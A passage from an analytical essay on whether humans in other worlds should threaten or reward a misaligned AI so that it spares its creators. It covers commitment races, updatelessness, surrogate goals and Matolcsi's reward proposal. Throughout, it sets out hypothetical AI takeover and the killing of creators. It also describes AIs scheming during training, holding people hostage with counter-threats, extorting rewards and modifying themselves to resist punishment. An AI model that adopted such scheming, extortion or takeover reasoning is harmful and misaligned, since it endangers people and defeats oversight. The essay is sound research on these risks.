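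People seldom make disastrous commitments, partly because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he imagines how badly that would have gone if she could have credibly committed to anything she liked. An AI could bind itself by altering its own code. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify more thought than people have given the problem, though he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome.

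### Two AIs that hate bullies

In Kokotajlo's most troubling example, two AIs think for a while about commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Neither sets out to exploit anyone, but one regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

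Both solutions are standard ways to divide the gains from a bargain. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the AIs have 100 planets to divide. A values every planet equally, while B values the first 50 equally and has no use for any more. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about two thirds of its maximum, or 67 planets for A and 33 for B.

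If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B has adopted Nash's, their claims add up to 117 planets. Each thinks the other is demanding 17 too many, and each has committed to punishing such excess demands. If the standards were swapped, A would claim 50 and B 33, leaving 17 planets unclaimed. Whether they go to war therefore depends on a technical choice that both AIs made in good faith before they knew anything about each other.

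### When the AI is the target

The race between a misaligned AI and its would-be punishers is similar. The AI could bind itself to ignore punishers, and they could bind themselves to punish it whatever its policy is. With the figures from the example of one planet against ten, the results are:

| | Punishers bind themselves | Punishers don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI binds itself to ignore them | AI loses 2.0, creators die | AI stays at 0, creators die |
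| AI leaves itself free | AI loses 0.8, creators live | AI stays at 0, creators die |

Punishers who haven't bound themselves and care only about consequences have no reason to punish anyone afterwards, so the AI gets 0 throughout the right-hand column. The AI gains by binding itself only if the punishers foresee its commitment before they choose and decide to leave it alone. Punishers who bind themselves without checking what the AI has committed to belong to u, the share who would punish an AI that refuses threats. A race therefore tends to raise u, which weakens the case for refusing.

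Punishers also have less to lose from a collision than the drivers do. If the AI has bound itself too, they lose only the resources they use to destroy some paperclips, leaving aside any other damage from carrying out the threat. Suppose they value the creators' lives at 100 units and would lose 5 by carrying out the penalty. Binding themselves without first checking what the AI has done is then worthwhile if more than one AI in 21 gives in.

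Other punishers may have different aims, such as a civilisation that wants AIs to use every resource and penalises any AI that leaves a planet to its creators. Suppose the worlds run by humans and those run by this rival share the weight of 0.2, and each side's penalty is 10 planets. In the alternative case, two rewarders make opposite offers of 10 planets. As in the original example, the AI takes the distant responses as fixed.

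| Weight of humans, weight of rival | Who responds | AI spares its creators | AI kills its creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10 | Two punishers | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.10, 0.10 | Two payers | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 0.15, 0.05 | Two punishers | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| 0.15, 0.05 | Two payers | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Conflicting threats and conflicting offers have the same effect on the AI's choice. If the two sides have equal weight, they cancel out and the AI kills its creators because it still wants the Earth. It spares them only if the humans' weight exceeds the rival's by more than 0.08. But conflicting threats leave the AI worse off than the baseline whatever it does, because obeying one punisher means disobeying the other. When the offers conflict, it can take the better one, and in this example either choice leaves it better off than if nobody had made an offer.

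Larger penalties make this worse. If both punishers double their penalties in the equal-weight case, the AI still kills its creators but loses 2.0, and the humans have to destroy twice as many paperclips for nothing. If two rewarders double their rewards, the AI gains 2.0 and the rewarder it turns down gives nothing, although rival offers increase the reward needed to save the Earth.

The rival would have no reason to add its penalty if it first learned that the humans' threat was certain to succeed. Punishers can therefore race to commit before each other, as well as before the AI. Nobody has evidence that such rivals exist, and the AI would have better reasons to expect human punishers, because it can infer their wishes from its own creators. But an AI that took both seriously would have an extra reason to adopt a policy of refusing threats, because giving in would no longer protect it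 from punishment.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He would accept an unfair demand only some of the time, as in Samin's rule, so that the agent making it gains no more on average than it would from a fair demand. Making the demand earlier doesn't help, because his response doesn't depend on who committed first.

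Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he doubted whether the AIs people build will be like that. Experts asked what rationality is tend to describe CDT, evidential decision theory or standard game theory, all of which are consequentialist in his sense. An AI might also pick up such ideas at an early, foolish stage and be caught in a commitment race before it outgrew them.

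Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had described properties a solution should have, and didn't claim to have derived one.

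Another commenter argued that the other player could use Yudkowsky's method against him. Yudkowsky penalises people who demand more than he thinks fair, to give them an incentive to adopt his standard. They could penalise him for departing from theirs, and each side would then be trying to train the other. Yudkowsky replied that if someone plays that way he refuses, and "sucks to be them". The commenter pointed out that the person who refuses also gets nothing. Kokotajlo's two AIs end up in roughly this position.

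Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, though he still gives the problem high priority. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to create and enforce their own norms. The comparison is less reassuring when the punishers are in other worlds, because no government can reach them and any norm against threats would have to work through prediction alone.

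### Moving the race into the prior

Forum writers often suggest that superintelligences will avoid these problems by choosing their policies updatelessly. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the appeal with a bet called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000 if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Paying gains you nothing once you have seen heads, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

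The agent judges its policy by its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything. In the coin example, the prior is plainly correct. In chicken, the agent needs beliefs about the other driver, and it could improve them by thinking. But if its choice depends on what it learns about the other driver, the other driver can exploit this by committing to go straight. An agent that worries about being exploited may therefore commit now, based on vague early beliefs. If both sides start out fairly confident that the other will back down, they both commit and crash, like the drivers who put the chance at 1%.

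Soto considers whether an agent could avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. He answers that this decision would itself depend on all the information, so others could exploit it too. If it didn't, the agent would be back to relying on its prior. He concludes that agents face a trade-off between learning and being hard to manipulate, and that nobody has found a general rule for how much to learn.

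Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents still learn new information, without fearing it, and then respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off is about which later actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will make this trade-off differently, and nothing guarantees that their choices will be compatible.

Soto also doubts that more intelligence will settle the matter. Getting smarter helps an AI beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Coordination may be like playing against the copy, since each side gets better at finding agreements and also at tricking the other out of a slightly larger share. Soto personally estimates a below 50% chance that most superintelligences will converge on a neat form of updatelessness that lets them coordinate easily, though he expects most strategic thinking to be safe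 in practice.

His trade-off poses a problem for the argument for refusing threats, which depends on u being small. If an AI investigates u and would give in if u were large, punishers have a reason to make u large. An AI that decides to refuse without investigating u gives them no such reason, but it may lose 2.0 planets to punishers who committed themselves just as early.

### An easy solution, and its flaw

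In April 2025 the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that there was no need to hurry to commit. Its opening story reverses the scheme for threatening an AI. Humans in 2050, with a friendly superintelligence, simulate a paperclip maximiser from a world where alignment failed. The simulated AI tells them it will one day simulate them in turn, and torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. They check its code, confirm that it would carry out the threat, and give in.

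According to the post, before running any simulation, the humans should have committed never to yield. They could have taken as long as they liked, because a threat can affect them only if they model the agent making it. If neither side models the other until it has committed, each has time to choose a moderate demand that will probably be compatible with the other's.

The demands might still overlap a little, so each side also commits to a limited punishment. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, only three points less than an even split would give them. The loss grows quickly as the claims increase. Under the same rule, two claims of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two claims of two thirds would leave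 both with nothing.

Within days the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Someone who refuses all ultimatums could add an exception for any agent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. If others make this exception, an agent that blindly binds itself to a harsh demand gets its way, and the race to commit first resumes. They might make it because it seems harmless, since it rewards nobody for responding to it and avoids a pointless clash with an agent that can no longer change. The author had already begun to worry that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side too accurately while deciding what to commit to. The proposal now offers only a way to stop small overlaps from ending in disaster.

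Soares distinguishes people who punish by nature from people who alter themselves to exploit the AI. This distinction runs into the same difficulty. An AI could try to yield only to the first kind, but they would be hard to tell apart from punishers who committed themselves to punishing while knowing nothing about the AI.

### Commitments that can be taken back

One remedy for hasty commitments is to delay them. Under a protocol called Boomerang, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it before then. In the game of chicken, a steering wheel thrown out of the car would come back like a boomerang, giving the driver one last chance to catch it. Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice throws out her wheel after one second, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his a second later. Before the delay ends, each files a final decision in a scrambled form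 that nobody else can read. Only Bob, who committed later, may make his decision depend on Alice's, so he files "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob's is withdrawn and he swerves.

Without the scrambling, the drivers would race to announce their final decisions. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so neither driver gains by revealing their own early. A further rule lets them use the delay to find a better outcome, such as both stopping while Bob publicly declares Alice the braver driver and pays her a little.

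The protocol needs a shared, trusted record of who committed when, and binding yourself must be easier there than anywhere else. The protocol's designer thinks adoption would be the hardest part. Governments or companies on one planet might manage it, but an AI and its punishers in other worlds can't, because they have no channel for filing commitments and no common time to establish who committed second.

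Without these rules, a simple promise to back down may make things worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its research agenda of April 2026, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because checking takes time, both might do so before seeing what the other has done. They could instead promise to withdraw their demands if they clashed. But each might expect the other to exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer a commitment it couldn't withdraw.

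### Making a clash less costly

Other remedies let the clash happen but reduce the damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a threat against Bob, who has an AI agent acting for him. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he cares about. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

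Alice has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate one of equal cost. The two best methods did about equally well, and both worked much better than simply instructing the model in a prompt. One was to train the model further on examples. The other used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and get the model's response to the translation. This three-step method had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models could do. They also don't show whether a threatener would switch targets.

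A paperclip maximiser could in principle give itself a surrogate goal. In the equal-weight example with two punishers, it killed its creators and lost 1.0 planets' worth of paperclips. If it had also made itself dislike the punishers burning an equal amount of their own resources, and they had threatened to do that instead, it would have lost no paperclips. This would help even an AI that meant to refuse every threat, because some punishers might carry out their threats anyway.

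Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In another kind, two agents keep the demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if bargaining fails they will simulate a war and honour the result. Kokotajlo's two AIs could accept this without settling whether Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky was right. Each would still think the other a bully, but they would avoid the damage of a real war.

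An agent might still not want to take part. If a clash becomes less harmful, the other side may demand more, much as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. The agents might also insist on different improvements and have to bargain over them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the result assumes agents can check exactly how others would have behaved in different circumstances, and that they hold certain beliefs about anyone who opts out. An AI with only a rough model of its punishers may not meet these assumptions.

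The centre thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that hasty commitments might prevent this. It gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody could approve the change. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an AI that had rushed to bind itself against punishers might be too late to use one.

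These remedies have limited benefit for the creators. They are meant to leave each side's demands and willingness to yield unchanged, so an AI that would have refused the punishers still refuses, and a less harmful penalty doesn't help the people the AI kills.

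## How could a threat backfire on those who make it?

The best argument for threatening the AI rather than rewarding it is that a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept if it works. The economist Schelling (1980) drew this contrast in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

Suppose humans in successful worlds respond to 1,000 misaligned AIs. Some give 10 planets to each AI that spares its creators. Others punish each AI that kills its creators, and each punishment uses up resources worth one planet to them.

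| Share of AIs that comply | Payers give up | Punishers give up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 planets | 1,000 planets |
| 10% | 1,000 planets | 900 planets |
| 90% | 9,000 planets | 100 planets |

Threats require giving up fewer planets per Earth saved than rewards do if more than one AI in 11 complies. If 90% comply, those who offer rewards give up 10 planets for each Earth they save, and those who make threats give up about a ninth of a planet. Anyone who mainly wants as many people as possible to survive has a good reason to prefer a threat that works this well.

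In the table, AIs yield to threats as often as they accept offers, but an AI that follows LDT would probably accept an offer and refuse a threat. If 90% accept the offer and only 5% yield to the threat, those who make offers save 900 Earths and give up 10 planets for each. Punishers give up 950 planets to save 50 Earths, or 19 planets for each. Punishers give up planets only when a threat fails, so if they could tell in advance which AIs would yield, they could threaten only those and save the 50 Earths without giving up any planets. They lose planets if they predict badly or punish regardless.

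### Penalties that achieve nothing

Schelling also noticed that an excessive promise wastes money, while an excessive threat is usually just unnecessary. If you threaten someone with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough, and they comply, you lose nothing by exaggerating. This tempts punishers to threaten enormous losses, especially if the AI gives their worlds little weight.

The temptation is weaker if the threat might fail. Schelling modelled a threat whose chance of failing doesn't depend on its size, and found that its maker should choose the smallest one that still deters. The maker can reduce the penalty, or threaten only a chance of carrying it out. In the example of one planet against ten, the AI loses 0.8 planets by sparing its creators and 2.0 if it kills them and punishers respond. A penalty just above 4 planets would therefore be enough, as would a slightly better than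 40% chance of the full 10. If the planets that punishers use shrink in proportion, they would use about 360 instead of 900 when 10% of AIs comply. Payers could also reduce their reward to just over 4 planets, so threats would still take fewer planets than rewards once more than one AI in 11 complies.

Schelling's model divides burglars into those who steal for money, whom the penalty deters, and those who steal for fun, whom no available penalty would deter. AIs might divide similarly into those that consider penalties in distant worlds and those that dismiss other worlds or refuse on principle to give in to threats. If so, a larger penalty only makes the outcome worse when the threat fails. But if AIs differ by degrees in how seriously they take distant worlds, a larger penalty deters more of them, and the case for moderate penalties is weaker.

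When an AI refuses, an ordinary threatener must either carry out a penalty that can't undo the refusal or lose credibility with the next target. Punishers in other worlds may have no next target watching them. But they can avoid spending resources on punishment only by bluffing, and a bluff works only on an AI that predicts them badly. Being left with a threat to carry out after a refusal is the best-supported way a threat could backfire, because it follows from the structure of threats and Schelling modelled it in detail.

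He also modelled threats that go off by accident, such as a guard dog that bites people who aren't trespassing. Punishers might misread a simulation and penalise an AI that spared its creators. This would use up resources and weaken the threat. Myerson (2018) points out in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that people have no reason to behave better if they expect punishment whatever they do. If punishers wrongly penalised compliant AIs 60% of the time, the AI in our example would no longer gain anything by complying.

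An all-or-nothing penalty could backfire even if nobody makes a mistake. Matolcsi expects that even an AI persuaded by his argument might kill many people during its takeover if speed mattered enough. If those deaths had already triggered the full penalty, the threat would give the AI no reason to spare the survivors. An all-or-nothing reward has the same problem. Matolcsi avoids it by reducing the reward for each death, and he would still give 2 planets to an AI that leaves some humans alive and free.

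### Retaliation by others

Agents that threaten an AI might provoke retaliation from more powerful ones. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* predicted that "fooling" young superintelligences would probably lead adult ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to fool or threaten any of them, since his deals would leave them better off. The commenter was talking about deception, but the worry applies at least as well to threats, which are meant to work by giving their target something to fear. It is only a conjecture, because the commenter didn't explain who the adults would be or why they would get involved.

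*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that agents might want to discourage extortion because they could become targets themselves, though each would prefer to leave the work to others. But they might see the punishers as retaliating against killers, which people who condemn extortion often accept. Civilisations that fear their own AIs might approve of the punishers, while AIs that had killed their creators presumably would not.

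Even a small risk of retaliation could make threats less attractive relative to offers. Suppose each penalty has a 5% chance of provoking someone into destroying 100 of the punishers' planets. Each penalty then carries an additional expected loss of 5 planets, so threats use fewer planets than offers only if more than 37.5% of AIs comply, instead of about 9%. If other agents also retaliated against successful threats, punishers would suffer losses even when AIs complied.

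### Counter-threats against the creators

The AI has hostages, because the punishers want to save the people it has conquered. It could adopt a policy of killing them quickly if nobody threatens it and making them suffer if somebody does. Like Bob's button in the example of Alice and Bob, this policy would make the outcome worse for the punishers if their threat failed.

The effect could be much larger here. In the earlier example, punishers valued the creators' lives at 100 units and lost 5 by carrying out a penalty, so committing to the penalty was worthwhile if more than one AI in 21 would give in. Suppose they also consider the creators' suffering 200 units worse than a quick death. They would now lose 205 units when a threat failed, so the commitment would be worthwhile only if more than two thirds of AIs would give in.

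The general point about counter-threats is sound, but applying it here is conjectural. A paperclip maximiser would have to give up some resources to keep people alive and hurt them. It also wouldn't need a counter-threat against selective punishers, because a policy of refusal already deters them, and it couldn't influence punishers who ignore its policy. A counter-threat would help only against people who would accept the waste of a useless penalty but not the suffering of their counterparts. Still, a counter-threat could make the outcome worse than extinction, so punishers ought to take even a fairly small chance of one seriously.

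### Losing the chance to trade

An AI that expected many threats might ignore all distant agents, including those offering rewards. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay came close to this idea, warning that AIs open to simulation arguments would die as soon as others learned to exploit them. An AI that foresaw this might ignore distant agents altogether.

In our example, the AI expects to gain 1.2 planets from the payers. If listening to distant agents also led it to give in to two demands, and it lost 0.8 planets to each, it would lose 0.4 planets overall and do better to ignore everyone. The punishers would then have prevented the deal with the payers, and the creators would die as a result.

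An AI that can distinguish threats from offers doesn't need to close itself off. The United States has a public policy of refusing to pay ransoms to terrorists, and still trades with most of the world. The danger is greater if the AI must choose early, before it understands which proposals it should refuse, or if it doesn't trust itself to resist a credible threat. Nobody has shown that threats would make an AI close itself off, and this is probably the most speculative of the dangers.

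Threats give their targets a reason to prepare. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, much of the contest takes place before anyone makes a threat, because potential victims look for ways to protect themselves, while potential traders try to make trade easier. Schelling describes a related dilemma, in which demonstrating a weapon makes a threat more believable but may help the enemy build a defence. Humans who publish their plan to punish AIs face the same problem. The plan works only if an AI knows about it, but an AI that learns about it earlier can also commit earlier to ignoring the punishers. An AI has no reason to defend itself against a promised reward.

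Punishers might also lose other trading partners. Making threats shows a willingness to be uncooperative and can rule out later trade with the target. But carrying out threats can also earn respect, as it can for the mafia, and a reputation for ruthlessness makes the next threat more credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the effect on reputation is usually bad for the threatener, but says this is far from clear. For humans with a friendly superintelligence, the loss could be large if they hoped to trade with many other civilisations that could predict how they treated weaker or more distant minds. It would be small if those civilisations cared only about what humans could offer them.

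### Whether it would be wrong

Some people would object to the penalties even if none of this happened. Matolcsi rejects threats mainly on moral grounds. He thinks it is wrong to "pessimize another agent's utility function", meaning to make the world as bad as possible by that agent's standards, even if the agent isn't sentient in a way we care about, and worse if it is.

The argument from sentience is easier to accept. Nobody knows whether a future AI could suffer, so punishers who made a copy miserable might be torturing someone. They could reduce this risk by instead destroying paperclips the AI would never see, but that would still frustrate its values. The claim that this is wrong in itself is more controversial. Many people would say that nobody is harmed when a paperclip disappears, and that threatening paperclips is justified if it saves billions of human lives.

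That answer works only if the threat saves lives. By the time the punishers destroy any paperclips, the AI has already refused and its creators are dead. The penalty can be justified only as part of a policy that saves people elsewhere, so the moral case for it depends on how many other AIs comply.

Punishing a simulated copy of the AI raises a further problem. Matolcsi would prefer the humans in his simulations to be unconscious imitations, or characters played by willing actors, so that no real person suffers. But a copy that killed them would then have killed nobody, so punishers who made it suffer would be punishing it for what it was willing to do, in order to influence another AI that it had never met. Withholding a reward from the copy seems much easier to defend.

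### Conditions that favour extortion

*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions that make extortion more or less likely to work. The table applies some of them to the scheme for punishing AIs.

| Condition | In the punishers' scheme | Effect on threats |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatener can gain, compared with the cost of failure | Billions of lives, against resources worth about a planet | Helps |
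| What the target loses by giving in, compared with the penalty | One planet, against 10 | Helps |
| Harm to the target, compared with harm to the threatener | 10 planets' worth of paperclips, against one planet | Helps |
| Allies who share the target's values | Probably few, if it wants only paperclips | Helps |
| Ways to show commitment | Punishers can't carry out part of the penalty first, and may act long after the AI decides | Hinders |
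| Counter-threats | The AI holds the creators | Hinders |
| Ability to check compliance | Complete for a simulated copy, indirect for the original | Mixed |
| Others who punish extortion | Unknown | Unclear |

The scheme looks attractive in a simple calculation because the payoffs favour the punishers. If nobody can retaliate against punishers in another world, they also have less to fear than extortionists on Earth. But other agents would be equally free to threaten them or the AI.

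Larger stakes make a threatened penalty more persuasive, but they also increase the damage if the AI refuses, unless it has a surrogate goal.

### Why the police are different

States threaten to imprison murderers, and few people consider this extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains this by asking whether most people are better off because the practice exists. Some countries also punish people who fail to help in an emergency. This is technically extortion if the person would otherwise have walked past, but most people benefit from such a law. By that standard, a rule against killing one's creators seems acceptable too.

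But a state is usually far stronger than the people it punishes and can observe much of what they do. It can arrest a burglar without risking its own existence, and other burglars can see that it carries out its threats. Schelling thought the chance of deterring a randomly chosen burglar presumably rises with the chance of catching and convicting one, so a state can deter more burglars by catching more of them. Punishers can't arrest the original AI, and it can learn how reliable their threats are only by predicting what the punishers will do.

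A simulated copy is in a position much more like the burglar's. Its simulators can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like, while no one in the original's own world has that power over the original.

Prison does some good even when deterrence has failed, because a murderer in a cell can't kill anyone outside it. But destroying paperclips in another universe doesn't restrain the AI that killed its creators, which can go on to kill anyone else it finds.

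## Do offers of reward escape these problems?

Matolcsi's proposal is specific enough to test against the problems that weaken threats. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he asks fairly little of an AI that has just taken over. It may prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but it must otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors ever harm the humans on Earth. Humans must be free to live there for at least a billion years, and the AI may intervene only as much as needed to stop them wiping themselves out. Once it has rewritten its code, it can take the rest of the universe.

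The AI has to do this before it makes itself much smarter or learns enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. Binding its successors may be hard, because it amounts to solving the alignment problem, so Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs. The people simulating it would then check its work with the help of their own superintelligence, and pay as follows:

| What the AI does | What it gets |
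|---|---|
| Binds itself in time and leaves humans alone | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over |
| Also improves Earth in ways the payers approve of and the inhabitants don't mind | Another 10 planets |
| Leaves only some humans alive, permanently and in freedom | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but keeps them running as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of living people |
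| Harms people needlessly, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation | At best, a server to run on |

Matolcsi wouldn't let an AI use its planets to torture sentient beings. If it loved hunting foxes, he might give it 30 planets instead of 10, on condition that it hunted robot foxes that feel nothing. He expects that some AIs would accept no deal he found acceptable. The AI has to guess most of this, but he thinks the guessing resembles how it learned in training to predict which answers people would approve of.

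### Why pay once the danger has passed?

Like people who threaten punishment, people who promise rewards have nothing to gain by following through once they are safe. Matolcsi expects to face this problem himself. Today he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets to prevent that seems trivial. A million years after a good outcome, he might have become a total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of welfare, and he would consider giving away ten planets a waste. He therefore wanted to commit himself in advance.

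Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He thinks acausal trade could be really frightening, and that people should promise only to think carefully about the argument later and to carry out the scheme if it still looks good. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit, because nothing people do today will bind them after superintelligence arrives. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which he would ignore as an adult.

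Matolcsi answered that if the child had solemnly promised only one part in 100 million of his fortune, a rich adult would usually keep the promise. Dai wasn't persuaded. Money matters less to people the more they have, so a rich adult hardly notices a small expense. But a future utilitarian who can fill any number of planets with happy lives might value the last planet as much as the first.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses nearly the same comparison to argue that humans shouldn't trust an AI. A mature superintelligence needn't feel bound by what it promised when it was young, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. But humanity would change a great deal too, so an AI has the same reason to distrust humans who promise it a reward.

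In the example of one planet against ten, let v be the share of payers, by weight, who actually pay. Sparing its creators then gains the AI 2v − 0.8 planets, so it should accept the offer if v is above 0.4. A commenter suggested that an AI with no idea whether humans would keep their word might put the chance at one half, and so expect to gain 0.2 planets. The same threshold of 0.4 applies to punishers who punish regardless, so doubts about credibility weaken both schemes equally.

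A punisher who thinks in terms of policies gives up on an AI that refuses threats, but a payer who thinks the same way keeps a policy of paying, because it saves people if AIs respond to it. Soares explains the reasoning using a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him when you reach a cash machine in town. Soares says he pays because, when he stands at the machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

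The payers in Matolcsi's scheme have to care about people who die in other worlds. One commenter cares only about the real world and would rather keep the money once he is standing at the machine. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, tried to give payers a more selfish reason by treating the scheme as insurance. He imagined three planets that each face a 50% chance of an AI takeover. If the planets that win pay the AIs that take over the others, everyone lives unless all three planets lose, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. All three would want to join before they knew which of them would need rescuing.

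Soares replied that nobody shares an insurance pool against cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. A civilisation that is good at alignment can discover that it is by thinking a little further, and then it has no reason to join. Greenblatt answered that at the age of ten the smoker would have wanted to join. Insurance therefore gives a safe civilisation a reason to contribute only if it still cares about what it would have agreed to before it knew it was safe. Matolcsi said that if he rewrote his essay he would emphasise insurance more, but it relies on much the same loyalty to an earlier self as his promise did.

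A more awkward problem is that the AI has to decide while it is still young. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a buyer to whom a working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one nothing. A salesman offers him a car for $8,000 and says it works. If salesmen can see that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, they offer him broken ones. Two minds that understand each other well enough can avoid this problem. The website describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different.

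An AI that has just taken over probably can't prove anything of this kind about people in another world. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay pointed out that its early choices then don't depend on whether the people offering rewards will deliver them. Those people therefore have the same reason to bluff as people who threaten punishment. The commenter thought a binding commitment by humanity might solve this, but Dai argued that nobody can make one.

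That leaves people who would give the reward out of loyalty or gratitude even if doing so achieved nothing further. Some people might also punish out of anger, but I expect people to feel more bound by a promise to a copy that has kept its side of the bargain than by a threat that has already failed.

Matolcsi ended up with a weaker pledge. He promises to argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, provided that humanity wins, he lives to see it, and nobody has found an unforeseen reason against the scheme.

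### When a reward becomes a ransom

The unforeseen reasons that worry him mostly concern blackmail. A firmer promise would give a well-meaning AI more confidence in the payers, but extortionists could also exploit it.

A paperclip maximiser kills its creators because it wants their planet. It would do this even if nobody ever offered rewards for sparing humans, so offering it something it values more than the planet is an ordinary trade. Another AI might have no use for the Earth, but threaten the people on it because it knows that someone elsewhere will reward it for sparing them. If nobody ever offered such rewards, it would leave them alone. Giving this AI what it wants rewards extortion, because those who do so would have been better off if it had never thought of them. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, it would gain nothing by killing people and might use up resources doing so.

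A harmless AI could become dangerous if it learns that others are willing to reward AIs for sparing their creators. Suppose an AI's takeover attempt would have an 80% chance of success. Allowing for the chance of failure, the AI expects to gain the equivalent of 2 planets by attempting a takeover and 3 by working honestly. It then learns that rewarders, with a weight of 0.2, give 10 planets to any AI that takes over and spares its creators.

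| Whom the payers reward | Value of scheming | Value of not scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 3 |
| Only AIs that take over and spare humans | 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 | 3 |
| Those AIs, and equally those that never scheme | 3.6 | 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 |

In the second row, the offer gives the AI a new reason to take over. Matolcsi added a rule to avoid such "perverse incentives". If a highly capable AI in a simulation decides not to scheme and lets its training align it, the simulators save a copy of it from before its values changed. They later revive this copy and reward it at least as well as they would reward an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

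The rule is sound within its limits, because those who follow it never make scheming more attractive than honesty. Matolcsi states it only for AIs that want to survive or to finish a limited task, but it needs to cover paperclip maximisers too. It also can't remove an AI's existing reasons to scheme, so an AI that expects to win a universe by scheming won't give that up for 10 planets. Those offering rewards also have to distinguish an AI that chose not to scheme from one that never could have, or they will owe planets to a great many harmless programs.

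If those offering the reward gave it only to AIs that would otherwise have killed humans, an AI could still gain by becoming more dangerous after a takeover. Matolcsi's standard terms avoid this because any AI that leaves humans alone gets 10 planets, whatever it would have done without the reward. But this means that AIs that were never going to hurt anyone also get planets.

His exceptions to the standard terms are riskier. He would offer more to an AI that loses more by sparing humans, and might give "quite a lot of stuff" to one with horrifying goals if it gave up the worst of them. An AI that foresaw this could increase its reward by making itself greedier or more horrifying. Those offering rewards would then have to work out which AIs had altered themselves, just as an AI facing punishers has to work out which of them made themselves stubborn on purpose. A fixed reward removes this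 incentive, but it won't save the Earth from an AI that genuinely values the Earth more than the reward.

### Rival bids

Other agents may want the Earth used for something else. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed world that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its own last planet into staples. He adds that this AI's world may have more weight than the humans' world.

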